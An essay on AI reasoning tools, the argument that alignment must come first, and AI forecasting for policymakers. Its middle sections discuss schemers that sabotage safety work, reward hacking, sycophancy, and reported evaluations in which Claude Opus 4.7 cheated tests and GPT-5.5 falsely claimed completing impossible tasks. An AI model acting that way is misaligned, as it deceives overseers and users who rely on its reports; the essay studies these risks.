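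Chen and colleagues suggest two further tools, both for forecasting. One would predict which faults the next generation of models is likely to have, so that people could build tests for them in time. The other would predict whether an experiment will work before anyone runs it. Such predictions would matter most for faults that appear only after days of work, because an agent does not have time to try 150 methods on them. Both tools would be epistemic AI in the ordinary sense, but other AI systems would be the main users of the second.

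## Whether trustworthy reasoning tools require alignment first

An AI forecaster that skews its estimates to please a minister may be worse than no forecaster, because she will act on those estimates more confidently than on her own guess. Reasoning tools need to be honest, and making AI systems honest is one of the main aims of alignment research. Alignment research therefore contributes to epistemic AI as well as benefiting from it.

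If people need trustworthy AI to solve alignment, but can't build it until they solve alignment, it is hard to see where they could start. Some people conclude that humans must solve alignment first.

### The case for alignment first

The argument has three premises:

1. Useful advice on the hardest questions will come only from very capable AI systems.
2. Very capable systems may mislead the people they advise, whether or not they intend to.
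3. People cannot check the advice well enough to notice.

If all three are true, nobody can safely rely on AI for hard questions, including alignment, until someone has solved alignment.

*The Compendium* (Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the argument that depends mainly on the third premise. If AI systems did the equivalent of decades of alignment research, people would have to find out whether it was correct, mistaken or deceptive. They could trust the systems' own assessment only if they had already solved alignment, so they would have to check the work themselves. Leahy and colleagues compare these reviewers to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins, and expect the review of a single breakthrough to take years. They call the plan of using AI to align AI in stages an "ordering error", because it assumes that a solution will be found along the way without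 explaining how.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) puts more weight on the danger of failing once. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky says he thinks ordinary scientists could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But early methods in a new field are often poor. People built neural networks for decades before they discovered and adopted a simple component that works much better than its predecessor. Yudkowsky expects the first attempt to align a dangerously powerful system to rely on similarly immature methods, with no second chance if it fails.

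Yudkowsky also defends the third premise, in a remark that Carlsmith quotes. He and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano have disagreed about alignment for years, and although both are honest, people "can't figure out who's right". Yudkowsky expects people to be even worse at judging advice from alien minds that may be lying.

Both groups still want AI companies to stop. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, said superhuman AI would kill everyone if anyone builds it soon with anything like today's methods and understanding. He and Connor Leahy argue for a global halt in another podcast episode, *The AI Doomers*.

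Even a halt would depend on better public reasoning. In replies to comments, *The Compendium* sees no good outcome unless the risks become common knowledge around the world, which it aims to achieve through communication and civic action. A trustworthy fact-checker could help with that without contributing to alignment research.

### Must useful systems be dangerous?

Carlsmith identifies three core objections to using AI labor for safety, and they correspond roughly to the three premises. The one closest to the first premise, *dangerous rogue options*, is that any system capable enough to help much would also be capable of disempowering humanity, so people would need to have largely aligned it before using it.

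Carlsmith replies that the system does not have to be superintelligent. He borrows the idea of an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He expects building one to be much easier than building an aligned superintelligence, and it cannot be harder, because an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify. If humans could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and use it to help with the remaining work, and they might be able to build the MVP even if they could not align a superintelligence unaided.

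Carlsmith also responds to the circularity objection. He argues that engineers may not need to make great conceptual advances in alignment to build an AI that can make them, just as they would not need to make great advances in physics to build an AI that can do physics. He is only cautiously optimistic about this. The comparison is imperfect because experiments can expose a bad AI physicist but may not expose a bad theory of what it means for a superintelligence to be safe.

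The first premise is weaker still for many reasoning tools. Elicit was useful for finding papers when it ran on GPT-3, which was far too limited to pose a threat. An AI that predicts next month's committee votes could probably work without being much more dangerous than today's chatbots.

Strategic advisers are a harder case. Carlsmith accepts that alignment research may require AI systems to think about dangerous subjects, such as human psychology, game theory and computer security. An adviser on relations between rival governments would need to understand at least psychology and game theory, and the same knowledge could help it manipulate the officials it advises.

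### Systems that mislead on purpose

The objection closest to the second premise is *differential sabotage*. An AI system that wants power might work honestly on most tasks but badly on safety, because it does not want people's safety efforts to succeed. Such a system could do flawed work or simply hold back good ideas. Carlsmith calls AI systems that behave like this schemers, and considers three ways around the problem:

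- Early expert-level systems may not be schemers at all, particularly if developers train them much as they train current ones.
- If schemers do arise, researchers may be able to detect them and change how they are trained.
- As a last resort, people could use possible schemers only for work that they can check very thoroughly. Carlsmith finds this idea frightening, and thinks it should be temporary at most.

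Carlsmith wrote in April 2025 that the models of the time were very unlikely to be scheming. His first reply depends on this also being true of later models, which someone has to establish again for each generation.

The way people divide up a task may also matter, because an AI system can contribute to research with a long-term goal without having such a goal itself. A system that extracts the number of patients from a medical trial has little need to understand its own situation or plan beyond the task, whereas an AI adviser that manages a government's ten-year strategy may well need to do both. This is a reason to prefer narrow tools where they are good enough, even though they do less to speed up strategic work.

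### Systems that mislead without a plan

AI advisers can also mislead people without any hidden aim. Bowkis and colleagues think that even without sabotage, automated alignment research could convince developers that a badly misaligned system is safe.

In developers' own evaluations of 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. These rates do not describe everyday use, because the evaluators chose tasks that could not be completed honestly. But people often ask strategic advisers questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as how a rival government will behave in ten years. The honest response may then be "I don't know", which is much like admitting that a coding task is impossible.

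Sycophancy is a closely related fault. Carlsmith distinguishes it from *reward hacking*, in which a system cheats to get a good evaluation, for example by bypassing the tests on its code. A sycophantic system wins approval by saying things that play to the evaluator's biases. Sycophancy was still common in 2026, even in one of the models that the A3 agent had trained to avoid it. It is especially damaging in a reasoning tool, because people often use such tools to find out whether they are wrong.

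Users may not notice a bad answer if the tool, like a skilled debater, can argue persuasively for either side of a question. Suppose an AI adviser convinces an official 60% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. When it convinces her, she should double her odds that the advice is right. If a more persuasive adviser convinces her 90% of the time in both cases, she should leave her odds unchanged. Greater persuasiveness can therefore make an official's own judgment a worse test of the advice, even if the adviser is right just as often.

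Researchers disagree about how much these faults matter for the larger problem. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

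*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a position between theirs and MIRI's. Its author, an alignment researcher, does not think AI systems are aligned well enough to take over alignment research, but also doubts that the field is missing a single clever idea. The author expects progress to come from many rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring and following users' intentions, and AI can help with these experiments. If that is right, alignment and reasoning tools can improve together, and neither has to be finished first.

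### Which answers people can check

Carlsmith's remaining objection, *evaluation failures*, corresponds to the third premise. People may be unable to get good work from a capable system because they cannot tell good work from bad. They may reward sycophancy and cheating by mistake, or be unable to judge an answer at all.

Leahy and colleagues' preschoolers can judge only the finished research. Carlsmith calls this *output-focused* evaluation and contrasts it with *process-focused* evaluation, which examines whatever produced the work. People usually combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts that he could have invented it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence, because a superintelligence could more easily have invented it.

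When researchers review a colleague's paper, they usually have good reason to think she was trying to get it right. They have less evidence that an AI system is trying to get things right, but they can study how its behavior carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. For example, researchers who can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3 could train a model on the easiest problems and test it on the middle ones. Success would be some evidence that the model will also do well on the hardest. This would be poor evidence about a scheming model, which could choose to behave well only where it expected people to check.

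Carlsmith also rejects the comparison with preschoolers for the task he has in mind. He argues that people need to recognise research as good as top human experts produce, which is much easier than judging a superintelligence's research. However, he doubts that a large team of untrained people could judge new work in string theory, even with AI help.

How well people can check an answer depends mostly on the type of task.

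| Task | How people can check it | When they find out | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range forecast | Compare many forecasts with events | Days or months later | Poor judgment about rare events |
| Benchmarked fix | Run tests that the AI has not seen | Within hours or days | Harm that no test measures |
| Claim about the literature | Read the cited papers | Minutes or hours later | Relevant papers that the AI left out |
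| Conceptual argument | Think about it and ask other experts | Possibly never | Mistakes that all the experts share |
| Long-range strategy | Watch what happens | Years later, if at all | What another strategy would have achieved |

The evidence is incomplete even for the easier rows. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* checked for damage to only three of a model's abilities, so a fix could have harmed another ability unnoticed. It also did not test whether the fixes would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

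Conceptual arguments are much harder to check. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual work include philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where people have a poor record of reaching agreement. He thinks AI systems may be good at such work. He already finds them helpful for thinking through conceptual questions, though this doesn't show that the conclusions reached are true.

Carlsmith is generally less worried about evaluation failures in forecasting than in conceptual alignment research. The third premise is therefore false for many short-term forecasts and mostly false for claims about the literature, but probably true for much of long-term strategy.

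### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues call the difficult cases *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus meets only the first condition, because it is hard to write down exactly what makes something look like a bus, but people can judge the answer reliably.

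Human experts have often been wrong about harder questions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. This delay did little harm, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that a similar delay in alignment could be dangerous, because a developer who is wrongly confident in a system's safety may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

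Errors in AI research will probably be harder to spot than errors in human research, for several reasons. Training AI on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems can also make mistakes that would not occur to a human reviewer. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would let the model being tested recognize the test. Agents may also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

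Even correct papers can lead to a wrong conclusion if reviewers treat them as independent when they share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not a schemer, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers start with even odds that a model is scheming, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, ten of them make the odds 1,024 to 1 in favor of safety, so the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, in which case their results would provide no evidence. If it is wrong, the chance of scheming is still 50%, so the overall risk is about 5%, or roughly fifty times the first estimate.

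This is also the weakest point in Carlsmith's reply to the charge of circularity. He hopes researchers can reach an alignment MVP mainly through experiments, but he accepts that someone will have to combine the results into an overall judgment of safety, and that this is partly conceptual work. Carlsmith thinks people could do it without much AI help, whereas Bowkis and colleagues think it could go disastrously wrong whether people or AI systems do it.

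Errors by most reasoning tools are less harmful and easier to correct than errors by AI that helps decide whether the next AI is safe. If a forecasting tool is wrong about a committee vote, its users lose little and learn how far to trust it. But if an AI adviser wrongly recommends releasing a dangerous model, there may be no opportunity to learn from the mistake. The case for alignment first is therefore much stronger for AI used in these safety decisions than for epistemic AI in general.

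### Epistemic misalignment and trust lock-in

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what will happen as AI systems do more of the work of building reasoning tools. Anyone with enough computing power could then develop a powerful tool quickly. It would be harder to make sure that the tool leads people towards the truth and that people trust the right tools.

Forethought uses the term *epistemic misalignment* for tools that steer people's thinking away from the truth without their noticing. This can happen when developers have no independent record of the right answers to train a tool on. A developer who rewards an AI philosopher for explanations that users find helpful may end up with one whose explanations are satisfying but wrong, even if the AI does not seek power. People might follow its advice and hand over the future to digital minds that are not conscious, or mistreat ones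 that are.

Developers can have people judge the answers when there is no ground truth. But as AI makes the rest of the work cheaper, human judgment will become relatively more expensive, and developers will be tempted to use less of it.

*Trust lock-in* happens when many people come to rely on a tool that does not deserve their trust, and keep relying on it partly because it recommends itself. Someone might design such a tool to promote a political agenda. Forethought thinks it is more likely that a mediocre early product would win users' trust before better ones existed, and that commercial incentives would lead its owner to make it praise itself and disparage its rivals.

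Forethought is especially worried about lock-in for tools that track misinformation. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgment and expert knowledge, and responsible organisations tend to have more of both. Automation would make computing power more important, and irresponsible organisations can buy it just as easily.

Alignment research would do much more to prevent epistemic misalignment than to prevent trust lock-in. A perfectly obedient fact-checker could favor its developer's political party if the developer told it to. Aligning a tool with its developer's intentions is therefore not enough to make it trustworthy to its users, who also need to know what those intentions are.

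Forethought's remedies for lock-in include tools that outsiders can inspect, and public evaluations by organisations that cannot afford to build the tools but have better incentives than the companies that can. It also recommends getting early versions into use where adoption is the main obstacle. If the people most worried about lock-in hold back, somebody else's tool will probably have the advantage of arriving first. This advice seems sound for AI forecasters, which can earn trust through a public record of accuracy. It is riskier for AI philosophers, and Forethought worries that people may adopt tools for conceptual research before anyone knows how to evaluate them.

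### Research that serves both aims

Work on scalable oversight could make both alignment research and reasoning tools more reliable. In one proposed method, *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge who knows less than either decides which answer is right. Researchers can test this on questions with known answers by having one system argue for the true answer and the other for a false one, then counting how often the judge chooses correctly.

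Carlsmith suggests several tests of this kind. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find errors they had missed. Bowkis and colleagues similarly propose tasks that only experts can judge.

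These experiments would also be good tests of a reasoning tool. An official who asks an AI adviser about biological weapons is usually in the same position as the physicist from another field, because she has to use advice she could not have produced herself.

*Process supervision*, the approach Ought hoped to demonstrate with Elicit, makes a system's work easier to check by dividing it into steps. Suppose someone asks whether a drug prevents strokes. A developer using *outcome* supervision would reward the system for reaching the right answer, which is possible only if somebody knows it. Under process supervision, the system finds the trials, extracts the results, judges the quality of each trial and combines the evidence. People check or reward each step, which they can do even when nobody knows the final answer. The approach could also make alignment research safer, because rewarding individual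 steps gives a system less reason to develop long-term aims.

Dividing up the work has drawbacks, however. Carlsmith cites a 2020 experiment by Ought in which splitting up coding tasks was less efficient than having one person do each task. He also expects it will often be hard to judge a paper one paragraph at a time. Bowkis and colleagues note that some steps will still require judgments on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. They add that existing methods do not cover how to combine the steps when their uncertainties are related, as in the example of the ten papers. Debate also requires true answers to be easier to defend than false ones, which is far from certain if the systems can argue persuasively for either.

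Research on forecasting might help with combining evidence, because forecasters also have to combine judgments that share sources and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on sets of related events to see whether they account for the connections between them. An AI that did this well on real events might also be better at weighing ten alignment papers that share a theory, although nobody has shown that the skill carries over.

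Using AI to help align AI is therefore not circular in principle. People can start with tools whose answers they can check against events, experiments or proofs, and use them to improve the methods for checking harder work. But errors could build up along the way. In the program that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of AI helps people assess whether the next is safe. If each assessment had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row were right would be about 60%. Forethought raises the same concern about AI systems that judge the accuracy of other AI systems, and asks how developers can ensure that early errors shrink with each round instead of growing.

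## AI forecasting for policymakers

Forecasting is one of the reasoning tasks on which people can come to trust an AI system before anyone has solved alignment, because they can check its forecasts against what happens. An accurate forecast makes people safer only if someone faces a decision that depends on the event, gets the probability, has a reason to believe it, has an option worth taking, and takes it.

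### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a government agency is deciding whether to require a safeguard, such as tighter security around the most capable AI models. The safeguard costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100. Officials put the chance of that loss at 8%, so the expected loss without the safeguard is 8. That is less than the safeguard costs, so they don't require it.

Now suppose an AI forecaster studies the question and will report a probability of either 20% or 5%. The officials think there is a 0.2 chance of the higher figure and a 0.8 chance of the lower one. (The weighted average is 8%, which matches their current estimate.) If the forecaster reports 20%, the expected loss without the safeguard is 20, so the officials pay 10 for it. If it reports 5%, they don't buy the safeguard and expect to lose 5. Their expected cost is now 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, down from 8, so the forecast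 is worth 2.

All of that value comes from the one case in five in which the forecast changes what the officials do. The forecast is worth nothing if they ignore it, and 1 if they act on a 20% warning only half the time. It is also worth nothing if no safeguard exists, because the officials would understand the danger better but still suffer the loss. In this sense, forecasting and governance capacity (the ability to design, pass and enforce safeguards) are complements.

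They stop being complements once safeguards become cheap enough, as the table shows for the same forecaster and the same loss.

| Cost of the safeguard | Expected cost without the forecast | Expected cost with the forecast | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard exists | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 20 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 14 | 8 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
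| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

As better governance lowers the cost of the safeguard from 20 to 8, the forecast becomes more valuable. Below 8 it becomes less valuable, because the officials would adopt the safeguard without a forecast, and at 5 no forecast would change their decision. Forecasts are therefore most useful when the decision is close. A regulator hardly needs one to justify a cheap hotline for reporting accidents, but might need a very good one to justify delaying a company's new model.

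A bad forecast can do harm. If the forecaster's 20% and 5% were unrelated to the real risk, which stayed at 8%, officials who trusted them would have an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4, which is worse than with no forecast. Officials therefore need evidence that the forecaster is accurate.

### Scoring a forecaster

The most common measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

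Some leaderboards convert the Brier score to a percentage. ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, uses a "Brier Index" on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. The index is 1 minus the square root of the difficulty-adjusted Brier score.

A small improvement in the Brier score can matter a lot to someone making a decision. In the agency's case, a forecaster who always answers 8% has an expected score of 0.0736, and one who answers 20% or 5% has an expected score of 0.0700. That 5% improvement cuts the officials' expected cost by a quarter. It would also be hard to detect, because it would take about 600 independent questions like this one for the expected gap between the two forecasters' scores to reach twice its standard error. Most comparisons between people and AI systems use far fewer questions.

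### AI systems against expert forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually one or more general language models with specialised software around them. The top-ranked system in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, collects recent articles and discards irrelevant or outdated ones. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and gives a final probability.

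ForecastBench contains only questions about events that have not happened when the forecasters answer, so nobody can look up the result. Its "dataset" questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more often require judgment about one-off events. When researchers introduced the benchmark, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model.

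By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the main leaderboard. Cassi AI's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In October 2025, the institute's trend line had pointed to parity slightly later, in November 2026, though with a range of more than two years.

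The human benchmark in this comparison is weak, however. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems' predictions on different questions in 2026. The institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's published data, the superforecasters' overall score gives their 57 resolved market questions as much weight as their 521 dataset questions, so half of the score depends on just 57 questions.

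Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes the same complaint more sharply in *Not So Fast*, comparing the benchmark to a race that the human runners left two years ago. The company's earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), points out that early rankings can also be short-lived. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its criticism of the 2024 baseline is correct, and the institute concedes it.

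Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. It hides the forecasts of its "Pros", a team of ten proven human forecasters, so the bots cannot copy them. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared the Pros' combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots on 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the next set of scores. A negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

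| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The scores depend on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the Pros gave the right answer about 22% more probability than the bots did, for example 61% when the bots gave 50%. A score of −1.25 means about 1% more.

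The gap between the bot team and the Pro team had almost vanished by 2026, but the 95% confidence interval for the spring score runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the teams may not be equally good. The comparison also treats the bots as a team. Individually, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, so an agency that averaged every cheap bot it could find would do much worse than one that chose a few good ones.

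AI's clearest win was in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. On September 5, 2026, an AI system won it for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system.

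But the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The cup also rewards forecasters for staying more accurate than others over time, which probably favors a program that can read the news all day. The comparison with the Pros scores each forecast at a single moment, so it gives less credit for constant updating. This may partly explain why AI won the cup while the Pros kept a tiny lead in the other comparison.

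Earlier claims that AI had matched the best forecasters deserve less weight, because most came from *backtesting*, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and about 80 outside works, explains how a model can have access to the answers. A search engine may give an article the wrong date, so that a model "forecasting" an election reads a report of the result. Telling a model to pretend that it doesn't know the outcome doesn't work well. Backtesting is still useful for improving a system, and several systems that did well in backtests later did well in live contests. But a live contest is much better evidence that AI has matched the best forecasters.

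On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems are now roughly level with expert humans. For most officials, the price is at least as important. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If each unit in the safeguard example is $1,000, the forecast is worth $2,000 to the agency, which is too little to justify hiring superforecasters but more than enough to justify buying an equally good forecast from an AI system. Officials could therefore use AI forecasts for thousands of minor decisions that nobody would have convened a panel for.

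### People who forecast with AI

Officials will usually consult an AI forecaster and then form their own view, so their accuracy when using the AI matters as well as the AI's own accuracy. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) tested this by giving 991 people six forecasting questions and one of three AI assistants. The first assistant followed the methods of superforecasters. The second was designed to be overconfident and to ignore *base rates* (how often similar events have happened before). The third, given to the control group, was a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions.

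People who used either the good or the bad assistant were between 24% and 28% more accurate than the control group. One question had an outsized effect on the results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

The assistant that gave poor advice may still have helped because people benefited from talking the question through or from the other information it supplied. The control group also had a weaker model, so part of the difference may come from the model rather than the advice. In either case, officials who feel that an assistant helped them can't conclude that its probabilities are good.

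The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the assistants ran on a model from 2023 or 2024 that forecast much worse than experts. People had good reason to correct their assistant. With a system as good as the Pros, an untrained official who adjusts the forecast may well make it worse. Expert forecasters are in a different position, and one at Mantic, a British forecasting startup, treats his company's AI like another professional whose opinion he can weigh against his own.

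### What governments have done with forecasts

Governments took an interest in forecasting long before language models could forecast. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded large forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The British government opened an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, part of the American policy research organisation RAND, has collected crowd forecasts on questions that matter to policymakers, and ForecastBench takes some of its market questions from the initiative. The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of AI experts and superforecasters about the future of AI.

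Some officials have started to use AI forecasters. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the startup Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for how regulation of its industry might develop. But a co-founder of Preseen, another startup, says that hedge funds have been the quickest to buy. A trader can act on a probability within minutes and soon find out whether the trade made money, while an official may first need a budget, legal authority and the agreement of another department.

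There is very little public evidence of how any of these forecasts changed a government's decisions. Forecasting platforms mostly publish their accuracy, which is much easier to measure.

Officials may not act on a forecast partly because a probability alone is hard to use. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues that decision-makers also need to know *why* an event is likely and what would make it more or less likely. An official who hears that there is a 20% chance of a serious cyberattack using AI this year can't tell from that whether to spend money on hospitals' computers or on tests of new models. A human panel would need another week to answer each follow-up question, whereas an AI forecaster can answer dozens in an afternoon. If those answers are as good as its original probabilities, the ability to answer follow-up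 questions quickly could matter more than any further gain in accuracy.

Officials also have to trust the system. Forethought wants governments and AI companies to see impressive demonstrations early, so that they invest before the most important decisions. It suggests that people may support a new method more readily before they know which side its results will favor, because they expect it to confirm what they already believe. By this logic, an agency should choose its forecaster and decide how to use it before a controversy, because a minister who has already announced a policy has more reason to reject a forecaster that predicts the policy will fail.

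Forethought also thinks that governments, opposition parties and AI companies may need access to powerful reasoning tools at about the same time, so that each can check what the others do with them. An opposition party could put the government's question to the same forecaster in slightly different words and see whether the answer changes. If two rival governments both trusted a system with a strong record, its forecasts could bring their expectations closer together, and they might find it easier to agree on a response.

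### Questions about policies

The contests above mostly test forecasts of what will happen, but policymakers usually want to know what will happen *if* they do something. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains why skill at the first may not carry over to the second. About a year before the essay appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters but expect gradual improvement, and are working on a new benchmark.

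Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Imagine that half of all years are dangerous and half are calm. Legislators pass a law requiring safety tests in 80% of the dangerous years and 20% of the calm ones. Without the law, the chance of a serious accident is 20% in a dangerous year and 5% in a calm one, and the law halves both. A forecaster who doesn't yet know what sort of year it will be should say:

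- If the law passes, the chance of an accident is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 8.5%.
- If it doesn't pass, the chance is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%.

Accidents appear slightly more likely if the law passes, although the law halves the risk in every year. Both forecasts are correct, but the law is more likely to pass when danger is high. Comparing the forecasts therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the law, which is what the official wanted to know.

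The remedy is to ask about dangerous and calm years separately. The law then turns out to cut the risk from 20% to 10% in dangerous years and from 5% to 2.5% in calm ones. The effects of real policies depend on many such circumstances. Ten of them, with two possibilities each, make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. At least one company already does something similar, according to Astral Codex Ten, but nobody has studied how well it works.

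Causal forecasts, which predict what a decision will cause, seem very hard to test in the real world because no one can observe what would have happened after a different decision. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the decision's effect. They can then compare the AI systems' ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts. Games are simpler than politics, so a good result would not prove that a system can judge a law, though a bad result would be a strong reason to doubt that it can.

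A forecaster's record also becomes harder to judge when officials act on its warnings. Suppose it reports a 20% chance of a loss, the agency adopts the safeguard, and no loss occurs. The safeguard may have prevented the loss, or the loss may never have been coming. If many officials respond to its warnings, their response will make the forecaster look too pessimistic. Forethought thinks this feedback will become serious only when people trust AI forecasters a great deal. An agency can prepare by asking for two probabilities, one with the safeguard and one without, and scoring only the one whose condition came true.

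### Forecasts about AI itself

The most useful forecasts for AI governance would be about AI, but Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. For example, in the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year.

The misses have two possible explanations, with different consequences for policy. They may all come from one mistake, underestimating the general trend. Progress in mathematics, coding and science tends to move together, so a forecaster who makes that mistake will be wrong about all of them at once, but might not be wrong next time. Or the usual forecasting method may be unsuitable for AI. Good forecasters normally start from base rates and adjust a little, and Metaculus's instructions to its own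 bots include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. This approach works well for elections and treaties but could fail repeatedly for a technology that improves very quickly.

If the second explanation is right, a system could top every leaderboard and still predict that a regulator has two years to prepare when the regulator has only six months. Telling the system to assume fast progress doesn't solve this. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute said the system then raises all its estimates about AI without working out what fast progress would imply. A regulator should therefore ask for the system's record on questions about AI as well as its overall score.

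The people most willing to act on forecasts work in AI safety. Astral Codex Ten points out that politicians are hard to persuade, but many people in AI safety already take forecasting seriously and could quickly use better forecasts in policy work and grantmaking.

### Distant and rare events

The Metaculus Cup tests forecasts about four months ahead. An agency planning a new laboratory or a treaty needs forecasts years ahead, and competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to be tested over such periods. Human forecasters become less accurate the further ahead they predict. Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. The accuracy of AI systems may decline more slowly or more quickly than that of humans.

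A ten-year forecast made in 2026 can't be scored until 2036. Forethought suggests training capable models only on old data, so that researchers could immediately score their long-range forecasts against events that have already happened. It would be difficult to keep all information about later events out of the training data and to find enough older text to make the models capable. Some distant events may also be unpredictable for anyone, much as weather forecasts become useless after about 15 days.

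Rare events cause a different problem, because accuracy scores barely change even when a forecast is wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose a safeguard still costs 10, but the loss it prevents is now 5,000. If the probability is 1%, the expected loss is 50 and the agency should adopt the safeguard. If it is 0.1%, the expected loss is 5 and the agency shouldn't. Yet if the true probability is 1%, a forecaster who always says 0.1% has an expected Brier score only 0.00008 worse than one who says 1%, which is too small a difference to detect on a leaderboard of a few hundred questions.

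Contests may encourage a practice that makes AI forecasters less useful for judging rare risks. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 38% of the winners in one Metaculus tournament capped their forecasts, keeping their bots' probabilities within set limits. Among the winners, capping had a stronger link with high scores than any other feature in the survey. Capping makes sense in a contest because one very confident mistake can wipe out months of gains. But a system with a floor of 1% gives the same answer for a one-in-a-hundred risk and a one-in-a-million risk. Anyone who uses a system to plan for catastrophes, including many of the losses that AI governance exists to prevent, needs to know whether it has such a floor.

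### What governance gives forecasters

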